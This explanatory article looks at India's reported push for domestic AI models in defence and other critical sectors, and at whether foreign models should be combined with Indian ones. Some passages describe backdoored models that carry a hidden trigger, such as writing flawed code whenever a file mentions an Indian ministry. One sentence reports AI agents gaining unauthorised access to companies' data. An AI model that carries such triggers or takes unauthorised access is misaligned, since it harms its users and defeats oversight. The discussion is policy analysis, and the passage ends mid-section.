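# India's possible preference for domestic AI models in critical sectors

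## What the November 2026 report said

In November 2026, Indian officials told a newspaper that the government may ask critical sectors, such as defence and aerospace, to prefer artificial intelligence (AI) developed in India and to avoid foreign frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The best-known suppliers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are American. India relies heavily on foreign AI, but since 2024 its government has also subsidised Indian organisations that build foundation models, which are large AI models, trained on broad data, that users can adapt to many tasks, from translation to writing software.

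The only first-hand source for the idea is *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, which the Indian financial daily Business Standard published late on 9 November 2026.

### The claims, one by one

The article contains a mild proposal and a severe one. The mild version is that critical sectors should "prioritise" Indian models. A department could comply by trying an Indian model first and buying a foreign one when the Indian one fails. The severe version comes from a single unnamed official, who told Business Standard that the push could include asking critical government departments, in the central government and in the states, to "completely avoid" frontier models and agents from non-Indian companies. (An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using software tools.)

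Even the severe version is hedged twice, since the government "could" decide to "ask". The official spoke of frontier models and agents, so on a literal reading a department might still use an older or smaller foreign model. It is unclear whether the official intended that exception.

According to one official, the government has asked some sectors, including defence, to review how they could use models and agents from the IndiaAI Mission, its programme for funding Indian AI. This is the only one of the officials' claims about the push that describes something that has already happened. The request does not oblige anyone to buy anything. The same official said those sectors are building their own language models on air-gapped systems, which have no connection to the internet or any other outside network.

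An official told Business Standard that the government wants enough technical capability to use Indian models in "crucial sectors", and that it is in constant talks with the developers about widening what their models can do. According to another remark, some Indian models have up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but no test was named. One official expected several developers to release their models over the next 12 to 15 months, or by about February 2028. If that timetable holds, a strict rule issued soon would take effect before some of the Indian models are available.

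The account of the government's intentions relies entirely on unnamed officials, of whom there were at least two. The figures for the Mission, 20 approved models and 12 developers, are better supported because a minister gave parliament the number of models and other public records identify the developers.

A day later, Hong, a correspondent for the South Korean news agency Newspim, wrote with fewer hedges than the original report that India was pursuing a plan to ban foreign models in core strategic fields and make Indian ones mandatory. Hong also described the sectors as ones that the government owns or operates. On that reading, a private aerospace supplier would fall outside the plan, at least at first.

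### What is missing, and where things stood in early December

Business Standard did not name the ministry that would issue the instruction, cite a legal text or give a date. It mentioned defence and aerospace as examples but did not list all the sectors covered or define an Indian model. Without these details, the instruction could be anything from a circular encouraging trials in two ministries to a binding order to every state government.

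No one in government has supplied them since. Rising Kashmir's *The Home-Grown Paradox*, an opinion piece from early December 2026, noted that no ministry had confirmed the plan on the record and that no order existed. News coverage up to 5 December contains no official denial either.

The lack of a denial is slight evidence for the report, because the government had publicly rejected a similar story a few months earlier. In July 2026 the news site ThePrint reported that a department under the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) had told ministries not to deploy cybersecurity models from OpenAI and Anthropic for the time being. According to Mint's *PIB debunks report claiming Centre asked ministries to avoid OpenAI, Anthropic*, ThePrint described an office memorandum and said that the finance ministry had asked in a letter to explore such tools and received a "firm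 no". A source told ThePrint that the concern was deploying too early and that the memorandum was not a permanent ban. The fact-checking unit of the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, called the story "fake" and denied that MeitY had issued any such direction.

So the government is willing to contradict reports of this kind. But the July story described a document, whose existence the government could confirm or deny. The November story described something officials may do, which leaves much less to deny. The government's silence about it is therefore poor evidence that a rule is coming.

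### Where a model runs, and who made it

The word "foreign" can refer to the company that developed a model or to the place where the model runs, and often only one of the two is foreign.

The analyst might use a hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, which runs on its supplier's or a cloud company's servers and is available over a network. When the analyst pastes in the file, the text goes to a data centre, where the model produces the summary and returns it. During that time, at least, a copy of the file is on a machine that the defence office does not control. The supplier also decides which version of the model is used and can close the account. However, the analyst needs only an ordinary computer and can use the strongest models that any company sells.

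Now suppose the office runs a model on a machine in its own building. The analyst's file then stays on that machine, and a supplier abroad cannot switch off the office's copy of the model. If the machine is air-gapped, staff have to carry in the model and each update on a disk. The office also has to buy and maintain the hardware, and it has fewer models to choose from. It can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run because the developer has published its parameters, the billions of numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. Otherwise, it needs a developer that agrees to install its model on a customer's premises.

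An agent increases the risk in both cases. The analyst might ask it to find every earlier file on the same supplier, compare the prices and draft a letter. The agent needs permission to search the archive and perhaps to use the mail system, so a fault or a leak can affect far more than one document.

None of this depends on the developer's nationality. An office can run a Chinese or American open-weight model on an air-gapped machine in Delhi, or send its files over a network to an Indian company's servers. Indian companies can also offer foreign models. In November 2026 Sarvam, a Bengaluru company that the IndiaAI Mission funds to build an Indian model, announced Token Factory, a service through which customers can use models including the Chinese DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi and Google's Gemma. Critics objected that a company with public support for an Indian model was selling access to Chinese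 ones.

MeitY's most senior civil servant, S. Krishnan, answered them on 25 November. Aryan (2026), in *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission*, reports that Krishnan saw no breach of the Mission's principles in hosting open-weight models to provide the service from India. Krishnan added that the government itself was using "some of these services", though it is unclear which ones. Still, these are a named official's remarks, made 16 days after the Business Standard article, and they don't fit well with a general aversion to foreign models inside government. They fit better with a rule that covers only a few sensitive offices, or one that restricts foreign hosting but allows foreign models on Indian machines.

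### The IndiaAI Mission

Any rule of this kind would send departments first to the models that the IndiaAI Mission funds. The government approved the Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (103.72 billion rupees). That is roughly $1.2 billion at the exchange rate used in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*, which gives one grant of ₹988 crore as $112 million.

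The IndiaAI Mission's official purpose is to build a "robust and inclusive AI ecosystem", and it funds much more than models. Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* lists ₹4,563 crore for computing capacity, or 44 per cent of the budget. Foundation models get ₹1,971 crore and startup financing ₹1,943 crore. Most of the rest pays for training people, developing applications and assembling datasets. Safe & Trusted AI receives about ₹20 crore, or 0.2 per cent. Officials were already discussing a larger budget in June 2026, according to Telecom Live's *Govt set to revamp IndiaAI Mission, higher outlay under discussion*.

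The Mission has favoured Indian developers from early on. In Rediff's *Big Tech May Miss Out on IndiaAI Mission Support* (2025), a senior official said that large technology companies were welcome to build language models but that giving them the Mission's incentives would not be fair. So far, this preference has determined who receives subsidies. The November idea would extend it to what government offices use, giving the subsidised companies customers as well as funds.

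MeitY chose the developers in two rounds from over 500 proposals, by Swarajya's count. It picked Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan AI (since renamed Chariot) in the first round and eight more in the second. In August 2026 Jitin Prasada, the minister of state for electronics and information technology, told the lower house of parliament that the 20 approved models are 12 large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text, and eight small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), so the state is funding these models without owning them.

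| Developer | Approved project | Released by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Large language models; a trillion-parameter model is in progress | Models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters; Indus |
| Soket | Open-source model of 120 billion parameters | EKA-1 (26 billion parameters) |
| Gnani | Voice model of 14 billion parameters | Speech-to-speech model |
| Chariot (formerly Gan AI) | Multilingual model of 70 billion parameters, with a focus on speech | Chariot-1 language and text-to-speech models |
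| BharatGen | Multilingual models of 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Several multilingual models |
| Avataar AI | AI avatars for Indian languages and for fields such as farming and health care | Video-generation model |
| ZenteiQ | Science-based model for industry | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B |
| Fractal | Reasoning model for science and medicine | None reported |
| Tech Mahindra | Language models | None reported |
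| GenLoop | Small models for India's 22 scheduled (constitutionally listed) languages | None reported |
| Intellihealth | Analysis of brain-wave recordings | None reported |
| Shodh AI | Discovery of new materials | None reported |

Seven of the twelve had therefore released something. The newest entry, Chariot-1, is more recent than the Business Standard article. MeitY launched it on 25 November, and IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes it as a pair of models that the company trained from scratch in India.

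The list of 20 is less useful to a defence ministry than its length suggests, since models that read brain waves or generate video will not summarise an analyst's file. Soket's project suits a ministry better. Its planned model had defence among its target sectors from the start, and Financial Express reports that EKA-1 can run in air-gapped environments, though at 26 billion parameters it is about a fifth of the size that MeitY approved. The table also shows why it would be hard to define which models count as "Indian". ZenteiQ, for example, trained its Dhir models from scratch, but on Google's chips in Google's cloud.

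### "Critical sectors" and the law

Business Standard's phrase "critical sectors" is easy to confuse with "critical information infrastructure", a term in Indian law. Section 70 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 defines the legal term as a computer resource whose incapacitation or destruction would have a "debilitating impact" on national security, the economy, public health or safety. The definition applies to particular computer systems, so it could cover a private company's system for controlling a power grid but might well exclude a payroll computer in the defence ministry.

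The National Critical Information Infrastructure Protection Centre (NCIIPC) is the agency responsible for protecting such systems. Its *Guidelines for Identification of Critical Information Infrastructure* (2019) explain how an organisation identifies them. The organisation first assesses how much its services matter nationally by considering how many people and transactions depend on them, how soon an outage would cause harm, how wide an area it would affect, and which other sectors it would disrupt. If the national impact is significant, the organisation sorts its internal processes into critical and non-critical. The computers behind the critical processes, and whatever they depend on, then count as critical information infrastructure. The government can give them that status in an office memorandum after consulting NCIIPC.

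It can go further and declare a system a "protected system" in the official gazette. Under section 70, as reproduced on the Income Tax Department's *Protected system* page, the central government prescribes security practices for these systems, and anyone who gains or attempts unauthorised access faces up to ten years in prison.

Rules that the government notified in 2014 define "critical sector" separately. They apply the same test of debilitating impact to whole sectors, without listing any. NCIIPC has kept a working list, which a 2016 essay from the Observer Research Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, gave as: power and energy; banking, finance and insurance; information and communication technology; transport; and e-governance and strategic public enterprises. Defence is not on the list. According to the essay, defence and intelligence bodies come under the legal framework but outside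 NCIIPC's charter, and the Defence Research and Development Organisation protects them instead.

Officials use the phrase "critical sectors" loosely. In Hindustan Times' *As it readies AI consultation paper, MeitY weighs sector-specific approach*, a MeitY official spoke in November of being "a little tight" in critical sectors, and the examples discussed were banking and the securities and commodities markets. A consultation paper on AI law might clarify the term, but Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* reported that it was still unpublished in early December. Until the government defines its terms, the reported plan could cover anything from a few military offices to every state-owned bank.

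Supporters of a requirement argue that defence and similar offices should use models that Indian organisations develop and control, because a foreign company or government could withdraw its model or learn from what the offices send it. Others favour a combination of Indian and foreign models. They argue that these offices should choose a model for each task, keeping secret work on machines they control and using foreign models where those do the job better.

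## The case for requiring Indian models in defence

Officials who want India's armed forces to use Indian models seldom claim that these are the best available. Their case rests on control, so it could survive proof that American models are better. Nobody in government has published it as a single argument, but speeches, interviews and briefings since February 2026 add up to roughly this:

1. Military work needs AI that will be available in a war or a diplomatic crisis.
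2. The armed forces must control the data that a model handles, the updates it receives and the uses they make of it.
3. A foreign supplier cannot guarantee either, because it answers to another government and sets its own terms.
4. In military work, a weaker model under Indian control can be worth more than a stronger one under foreign control.
5. So the armed forces should use Indian models, even where these lag.

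Rajesh Kumar Singh, the defence secretary and the ministry's top civil servant, has made the supply argument most bluntly. According to the Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran, he said that India must develop its own "AI layer" for the armed forces because either nobody else would hand over such technology or it was too important to depend on foreign companies for it. He said India would develop the technology itself as far as possible, but did not rule out working with friendly countries. In April 2026 the cabinet secretary, T. V. Somanathan, told the army's senior officers that India needed sovereign AI models and resilient supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *Armed forces sign MoU with Sarvam to boost AI capabilities*.

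Besides keeping its data secret, a buyer has to worry about what went into the model. Chandrika Kaushik, a director general at the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the defence ministry's research arm, raised this at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In NDTV's *'Human Brain Would...': DRDO Chief On How AI Helps Defence Forces*, Kaushik said that India could "never be fully sure" how well foreign models or datasets would work. They might contain vulnerabilities, biases or backdoors (deliberately planted weaknesses). Kaushik wanted India to train its own models on its own datasets, to suit the conditions in which its forces operate. In GovInsider's *To beat AI-powered attacks, India's Ministry of Defence is fighting fire*, Vivek Yadav, the ministry's director of IT and cybersecurity, made the milder claim that training on domestic and internal data "can reduce"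 reliance on external systems.

A supplier may also object to what a customer does with its model. Business Today's *AI in warfare* (2026) discusses India's plans alongside the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which followed reports that US forces had used Anthropic's Claude model in active operations. Anthropic objected to the use of its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. If an American company tries to limit how its own country's military uses its models, the Indian military has little reason to expect freer terms. An Indian supplier might also object to some uses, but the dispute would at least fall under Indian law.

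Another argument concerns the supplier's government. Early in 2026 senior US officials said they expected allies, including India, to build their AI products on the "American AI stack", the chips, cloud services and models that applications run on. An ally that builds only the applications depends on the United States for all of these layers. The Indian Express reported that the remarks irked New Delhi, but it did not name anyone who was irritated and appears to be the only outlet to have reported this.

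### The May 2026 talks

In the same May 2026 article, three senior officials said the defence ministry was talking to Sarvam and BharatGen, a government-backed non-profit, about fitting their models into India's existing defence systems. New Delhi had learned from the conflicts in Iran and Ukraine that AI could change the course of a war, in attack as well as defence. US forces had used systems from companies such as Palantir in strikes on Iran. The Indian Express also described China's work on AI for command systems, drone swarms and target recognition.

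These wars are good evidence that AI is useful to an army, but weaker evidence that an army needs a model from its own country. The American forces that struck Iran used American tools, so their experience doesn't show how a foreign supplier would behave.

One official said the idea was "to have an Indian version of Palantir as soon as possible". Palantir sells software that combines a military's scattered data and helps commanders act on it. That software can run on other companies' foundation models, so India could build its own Palantir and still depend on an American model. A second official opposed that arrangement in defence, saying that a product "wrapper" around an American model might work in other fields, but strategic sectors needed technology of their own, or at least investment in it.

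Another official saw a growing strategic need to invest in an Indian foundation model "even if we're behind the curve". An official, relaying what Indian developers had told the government, said that the models from Sarvam and BharatGen were not very different from those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, or could close the gap. Developers who hope for defence work have an interest in a favourable comparison, and DeepSeek's models are not the strongest foreign ones.

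Whether a weaker Indian model is the better choice depends on how often the foreign model would be unavailable. As a rough calculation, suppose that an Indian model does a fraction *r* of the useful work that a foreign model does, and that the foreign model is available with probability *p* when the forces need it. The Indian model is the better choice if *r* is greater than *p*. If *r* is 0.8, the most that the official quoted by Business Standard claimed for Indian models, the Indian model is better only if the forces expect the foreign model to be unavailable more than one time in five. If *r* is 0.6, they would have to expect it to be unavailable more than two times in five.

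That is a high bar in peacetime. Supporters could reply that peacetime is the wrong test, because a cut-off is most likely during a war or a dispute with Washington, when the model's work matters most. The calculation also omits leaks and hidden flaws, which are reasons to avoid a foreign model even while it is available. On the other hand, it assumes that a model with 80 per cent of the ability provides 80 per cent of the benefit, and some jobs depend mostly on the missing 20 per cent.

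### Plans and systems in use

The talks led to a five-year memorandum of understanding between Sarvam and Headquarters Integrated Defence Staff (HQ IDS), the defence ministry body that coordinates the army, navy and air force. Under the agreement, which Sarvam announced on 27 October 2026, the company will design, develop and deploy AI applications for operations, training and decision support in all three services, and provide technical support afterwards.

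In *Sarvam to build AI framework for Army, Navy and Air Force*, Das lists the focus areas as decision support, target acquisition and data fusion across the "sensor-to-shooter loop", the chain of steps from detecting a target to firing at it. Target acquisition means finding, identifying and locating a target precisely enough to strike it. Data fusion means merging feeds from sources such as radars, satellites and drones into one picture. Singh gave the same three uses as the reason for an Indian AI layer.

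Sarvam said that humans would keep oversight of operational decisions under its first major agreement on targeting. Requiring a person to approve each strike is very different from having a person only supervise a system that proposes targets, and Sarvam did not explain in its announcement which it meant.

The three services will share the same foundation models, software for running agents, and systems for interpreting maps and images. Chanakya, a division of Sarvam kept separate from the rest of the company, will do the work using models including Sarvam 105B. Sarvam says it will deploy the result on "sovereign infrastructure". In a post on X, HQ IDS stressed "data sovereignty" and responsible AI. Mint pointed out that running an Indian model in a controlled environment can give the forces more say over where data is stored, who has access and when the software changes, but added that the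 actual advantage depends on how the models perform.

A memorandum of this kind sets the terms for later projects. Hindustan Times and Das report no contract value, first project or delivery date. In April, Business Today, citing The Economic Times, reported that the defence ministry was in advanced talks with Sarvam and other startups about a ₹300 crore centre for military AI, which would train systems on data about India's terrain and climate. It is unclear what became of that plan.

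The other prominent project is a DRDO model for cyber defence, though there is little public evidence for it. Indian Defense News' *India's DRDO Develops Indigenous AI For Cyber Defence And Military Security*, which summarises a News18 report, says DRDO envisages a language model of 30 to 70 billion parameters. It would run in an air-gapped environment, with its parameters, training data, logs and outputs confined to defence networks. The model would search software for flaws, write attack code to confirm them, and recommend repairs to a human analyst. Indian Defense News overstates the model's standing by putting one of this size in the same class as advanced global models, since Sarvam 105B is already larger.

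DRDO's own records support only part of the story. On 4 June 2026 it published *Development of an Indigenous Zero-Day Vulnerability Discovery Framework* (2026), a call for expressions of interest. (A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.) The call's subject matches the reported model, but the notice does not mention AI or a number of parameters, so the link between them is an inference. Such a call is also an early step, in which an agency finds out who might do the work. InfraLens' *Indigenous Zero-Day Vulnerability Discovery Framework* (2026), a listing of the tender, gives a closing date of 25 June and no value. Twenty minutes after the first call, DRDO (2026) published another, for a framework to assess vulnerabilities in large language models. DRDO would need such testing whoever built the models.

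At least one Indian language model for the army has progressed further. Neuralix AI built a platform around the model under a defence ministry innovation programme, for tasks such as supporting commanders and processing documents. India Strategic reports that the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, launched the platform at a conference in Delhi, but this does not show how widely the army uses it. Some civilian models could also be used in defence. Hindustan Times' *Two government-backed startups release sovereign AI models* (2026) describes models from Soket and ZenteiQ that run offline and handle coding, mathematics and science.

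| Work | Stage by early December 2026 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| ₹300 crore centre for military AI | Talks in April; no opening reported | Business Today |
| DRDO cyber model | Plan; a call on the same subject closed in June | Indian Defense News, DRDO |
| Sarvam and HQ IDS | Framework agreement signed in October | Das |
| Neuralix platform for the army | Launched; extent of use unknown | India Strategic |
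| AI in the air command and control system | Used in Operation Sindoor, India's 2025 strikes on Pakistan | The Indian Express |
| Army tools for predicting enemy moves | Used against a Chinese attempt at Yangtse, on the disputed border | The Indian Express |

The AI systems that Indian forces have used in combat were built for particular jobs. During Operation Sindoor, AI processed sensor data to locate enemy positions, and weather systems that drew on 26 years of data helped with long-range targeting. Nobody has described these as general-purpose language models. Their use shows that Indian forces can use AI, but not whether an Indian foundation model is good enough. It also suggests that a rule about frontier models would affect only part of military AI, much of which processes sensor data at great speed.

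### Where small models are enough

A weaker model is easiest to justify when the task is narrow. A drone that watches a mountain road for vehicles has to recognise a limited set of objects quickly, using a computer it can carry and power. It cannot rely on a link to a data centre, because the enemy may jam the signal. A frontier model would be far too large to run on board, and the drone would not need most of its capabilities.

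Jain and Thakur, two policy staff in the office of the government's principal scientific adviser, make the general case for small language models in a white paper. Small models need less data and energy, and developers can tune them for one sector and run them on devices in the field. Their examples are civilian, such as farming and health, and the paper does not state official policy. But in May a senior official made a similar case for military use, telling The Indian Express that small Indian models could guide autonomous systems for surveillance, reconnaissance and target mapping, and help with "intelligence fusion".

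A narrow job is also easier to test. If a model only has to find vehicles, DRDO can show it thousands of images and count the mistakes. In Business Standard's *DRDO DG Chandrika Kaushik stresses need for indigenous AI in defence sector* (2026), Kaushik said that AI was already moving onto the battlefield and that DRDO had developed a framework for assessing whether such systems can be trusted and guidelines for validating them.

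Intelligence fusion, which combines intercepted signals, images and reports from human sources into one account of a threat, fits the official's list less well. Some of that material will be false or in unexpected languages. A small model can sort and label it, but judging what it all means requires broad ability, where the largest models have an advantage.

The argument fails more clearly in cyber defence. Defenders searching software for flaws are racing attackers who may have a better model and can exploit flaws that a weaker one misses. In July 2026 S. Krishnan of MeitY said that open-source and other models performed about 60 per cent as well as Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding unknown flaws. CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, was using these models to find and fix what it could before Mythos became widely available, according to Mint's *India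 tests open-source AI models to gauge cyber flaws as threats escalate*.

Abhishek Upperwal, the founder of Soket, expects Indian models to reach 60 to 70 per cent of frontier ability in cybersecurity at first. In Outlook Business' *Facing AI-Powered Attackers, India's AI Labs Race*, he argues that such models are still worth having, because a bank could search its code inside its own data centre without sending it to an outside company. That level of ability is reasonable for a first line of defence, but the government has not settled for it. CERT-In has since obtained access to Mythos and is running small, controlled experiments with it.

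### Learning by building

Supporters can concede that today's Indian models are too weak for some jobs and still argue that the armed forces should use them because the models will stay weak if nobody does. Rishi Bal, BharatGen's chief executive, told Outlook Business that building models is like building chip factories. A country's first factory will not match the most advanced ones, but the country learns from running it. Upperwal expects Soket to need several rounds of development to match Mythos. Soket is starting with a model that points engineers to suspected flaws and plans to follow it with one that writes the repairs.

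Developers could learn things from the armed forces that they cannot learn elsewhere. The forces hold radar data and field reports that no company can collect, and only their own analysts can tell when a model's summary has missed something important. The HQ IDS agreement is meant to encourage such learning, and IANS's *Defence Ministry arm, Sarvam sign pact for tri-service AI projects* (2026) reports that lessons from one service's projects can feed into the next. Chanakya's separation from Sarvam's civilian work limits the benefit, though. It protects military secrets, but it must also keep some of what the division learns from reaching the civilian models.

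Learning is also the best reason for a requirement rather than just advice. An office that is free to choose will tend to take the strongest tool available, since it benefits now, while the harm from dependence comes later and falls on the whole country. If every office does the same, Indian developers never get the demanding customer they need. Yet this doesn't justify a ban. Developers would also learn from a rule that every office must try an Indian model first, which fits Singh's "as far as possible" better than the instruction to "completely avoid" foreign frontier models that an unnamed official floated in November. A ban would also leave soldiers with poorer tools while developers learned.

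### Foreign models as a fallback

A hosted foreign model would be a risky backup for armed forces that use Indian models from day to day. They would need it for tasks the Indian models cannot do, most of all in a crisis, which is when its supplier or the supplier's government is most likely to withhold it. In June 2026, the United States barred access to Mythos for almost three weeks, showing that it could withhold a model at short notice. Upperwal similarly argues that even after India gets the access to Mythos it is waiting for, the supplier can withdraw that access or hold back the next version.

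To keep a foreign model as a fallback, the forces would also have to connect it to military data, clear it to handle that data, test it and train staff to use it. They cannot switch in an emergency unless they have done this in advance, but doing so gives the supplier much of the access that they wanted to deny it. A hosted fallback is also no help with secret files that may not leave an air-gapped network. Finally, staff who have a better model in reserve will find reasons to use it, and the Indian model will then lose the regular use that was supposed to improve it.

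These replies are much weaker against an open-weight model that the armed forces have already downloaded and tested on their own air-gapped machines. Its developer cannot withdraw or monitor that copy and has no practical way to stop a use it dislikes. Supporters of a strict rule can still cite Kaushik's worry about backdoors, the risk that the developer stops publishing new versions, and the skill India gains by training its own models. But their argument starts with assured supply, which a foreign open-weight model on an Indian military network would provide about as well as Sarvam's would, and both would run on foreign chips.

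## The case for combining Indian and foreign models

On 8 October 2026, a month before the Business Standard article, S. Krishnan of MeitY told reporters in New Delhi that India needed "a judicious mix" of domestic and global AI because "we are an open country both economically and socially".

According to The Tribune's *Use of proprietary AI models poses data transfer risks*, Krishnan warned that a proprietary model can take Indian data abroad and learn from what users enter. India was therefore building its own models and considering open-weight ones that it could run without sending data out of the country. Asked whether companies on the government's approved list would have to keep data in India, Krishnan said that would depend on the kind of data.

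The main argument for combining Indian and foreign models is that a government office holds some files that an enemy would want and many that it publishes anyway, and no one kind of model is best for both. For each task, the office should therefore use the strongest model that the sensitivity of the data allows. A ministry official made a similar point in June, in Rediff's *How India Is Building AI Resilience Amid Global Access Restrictions* (2026), grouping open-source and Indian models as substitutes that could do "a fair amount of work" in place of a frontier model.

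### A hosted model for less sensitive work

Suppose a state revenue department wants a better website for paying property tax. The tax rules are public, so staff can send them to a hosted foreign model, along with the website's code and some made-up taxpayer records, while keeping the real records within the department. The model rewrites the code, staff check it, and the department runs the finished site on its own servers. If the supplier withdraws the model a month later, the site will still work, whereas a chatbot that sends every taxpayer's question to the model would stop working that day.

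The department gives up control over anything it sends, and it relies on staff to sort files correctly, which is difficult because several harmless files can reveal a secret when read together. It would also have to work out much of the contract itself. Ojha (2026), in *सरकार ने OpenAI और Anthropic के AI मॉडल्स को मंत्रालयों में इस्तेमाल*, points out that India has rules on data localisation and cloud services but no clear policy on buying AI, including where a model may process data and how long the supplier may keep its logs.

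Suppliers have started to address where data is processed. By August 2026 Anthropic was processing some requests to its Claude models inside India. The company's announcement, carried by NDTV, mentioned state governments and public health programmes whose personal data cannot leave the country. Anthropic does this on capacity it rents in Amazon's Indian cloud region, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. The data therefore stays in India, but on one American company's machines, and another American company supplies the model. This may satisfy a rule about where data goes, but it doesn't help an office that fears losing access.

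### A foreign open-weight model on Indian machines

Pranay Kotasthane and Bharath Reddy, researchers at the Takshashila Institution, a policy institute in Bengaluru, argued in July for running Chinese open-weight models on Indian hardware, the option that many Indian firms find most alarming. In Hindustan Times' *Let's make China work for us, securely*, they say that this may leave India more sovereign than using an American hosted model would. They compare the developer of a downloaded model to a textbook author, who is not "in the loop" when someone abroad reads the book.

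Some advocates of self-reliance accept foreign models if they are open-source. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Made in India AI, for India and the world* called for the government to use only sovereign or open-source models, on sovereign infrastructure, for its internal work. It objected to closed models that nobody outside the company can audit. Such a rule would admit DeepSeek's published models and exclude ChatGPT, while a rule based on trust in the developer's country would do close to the opposite.

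The usual objection is that a Chinese model may contain a backdoor, and people who raise it can mean either of two things. They may fear that the model will send data to China. A file of parameters cannot open a network connection by itself, and on an air-gapped machine there is no connection to open, so the textbook comparison answers this fear well. (An agent with permission to use the internet would be another matter.)

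Or they may fear that the developer trained the model to behave normally until it meets some trigger and then to give subtly bad answers. It might, for instance, write code with a hidden flaw whenever the file mentions an Indian ministry. An air gap wouldn't prevent this, because the harm is in the answer. Kotasthane and Reddy acknowledge the danger but reply that it is not specific to open-weight models. That is true, but an Indian general worries about a Chinese model because its developer answers to a government with which India has a disputed border. Olaf Schulz of the Mercator Institute for China Studies made the general point at a conference in New Delhi in December that "we shouldn't put the US and China in the same box". Business Standard's *India must be at the table in the AI debate* reports that he cited China's record of cyber operations and economic coercion.

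A better reply than Kotasthane and Reddy's is that Indian testers can examine an open-weight model for as long as they like, retrain it, and compare its answers with those of a model from another country. They can do less of this with a hosted model. Such tests can find a trigger but can't prove that there is none, so it would be sensible to keep Chinese models away from military code and from intelligence about China, and to use them for work where a bad answer does little damage or is easy to spot. An office can also choose an open-weight model from elsewhere, though it would probably be less capable.

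Kotasthane and Reddy also tested for censorship by sending questions to the same Chinese models through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to models on many companies' servers. The answers were censored when Chinese companies hosted the models and tended to be neutral when others did. This suggests that at least part of the censorship comes from the hosting rather than the models' parameters. The experiment seems to have been informal, and it did not test for hidden triggers.

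An office that relies on open-weight models also has no right to the next version. In July Kotasthane and Reddy expected China to curb access to its leading models, possibly within 18 months. Beijing published draft export controls three months later. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the draft covers models that meet certain thresholds, including two trillion parameters, 10^26 training operations, or a global top-ten place on relevant leaderboards. It exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. If the final rules are strict about parameters, Indian offices could still use the newest Chinese models, but only by sending their data to the supplier's servers. The rules would not affect models that India has already downloaded.

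New Chinese models are already less useful for confirming security flaws, a defensive task that requires some offensive ability. Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026) reports that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot AI have reduced the offensive cyber abilities of their latest models while strengthening the defensive ones.

US restrictions on DeepSeek in government systems also cover products built with DeepSeek's technology, according to Open Magazine's *Why the US Wants DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026). An Indian company that sells to both the Indian and US governments might therefore need two versions of its product.

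### Negotiated access: the Mythos talks

Some models are not sold openly or available to download. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair software before attackers gained similar tools. None of the first partners was Indian. Mint's *India in talks with US for 'equitable' access to Anthropic's Mythos* reports that New Delhi began negotiating with Washington that month and did not want to favour some Indian companies over others. Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026) reports that by late May, Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services were checking their own software for weaknesses that Mythos might find, and Infosys was working on patches for Finacle, its widely used banking software.

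On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including India. Press accounts differ on what India received.

Business Standard's *Govt's cybersecurity efforts get Anthropic's Claude Mythos boost*, from 5 June, said that government agencies including CERT-In and NCIIPC "have been provided access" to the model. Two days later, The Indian Express's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that CERT-In, NCIIPC and two other agencies were "understood to have received access", though its headline said they were "set to get" it. NDTV Profit's *Select Govt Agencies, Indian Firms Gain Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* quoted sources who put the number of Indian organisations with access in single digits but did not name any.

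On 3 July, Krishnan said that India was still "talking with American counterparts" about joining Glasswing, according to Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). Ten days later, he called the process "still under negotiation" and described CERT-In's work with weaker substitute models as a "dry run", according to *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). In November, The Indian Express reported that CERT-In had "recently" received access, and said its own June story had described the agency only as "in contention".

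Some of the confusion may arise because two models were involved. The June expansion concerned Mythos Preview. Later that month, a US directive forced Anthropic to switch off a newer model, Mythos 5, which India was seeking in July. But Krishnan spoke of joining Glasswing itself, which CERT-In would not have needed to do if it were already a working member. Anthropic had also said that new partners must meet its security requirements before they gain access. Most likely, Anthropic or the government selected the agencies in June, but CERT-In could not use Mythos until the autumn. In any case, a named official's repeated statements should count for more than what unnamed sources "understood".

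CERT-In now has access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the Indian Express reports that it is running small, controlled experiments because it is wary of giving large amounts of sensitive data to a powerful model on someone else's servers. The agency had also just disclosed that AI agents had gained unauthorised access to Indian firms' data, and the newspaper identified the agents as Anthropic's and OpenAI's. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) quotes ministry sources as saying that "the cure should not be worse than the problem". A leaked list of unrepaired flaws in a power grid's software, for example, would help an attacker.

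After seven months of diplomacy, CERT-In has Mythos but, out of caution, is not yet willing to use it on the most important systems. The agency can use small datasets to learn how good the model is at finding flaws, but most of the flaws in the systems it has held back will remain.

### Promises to a trusted partner

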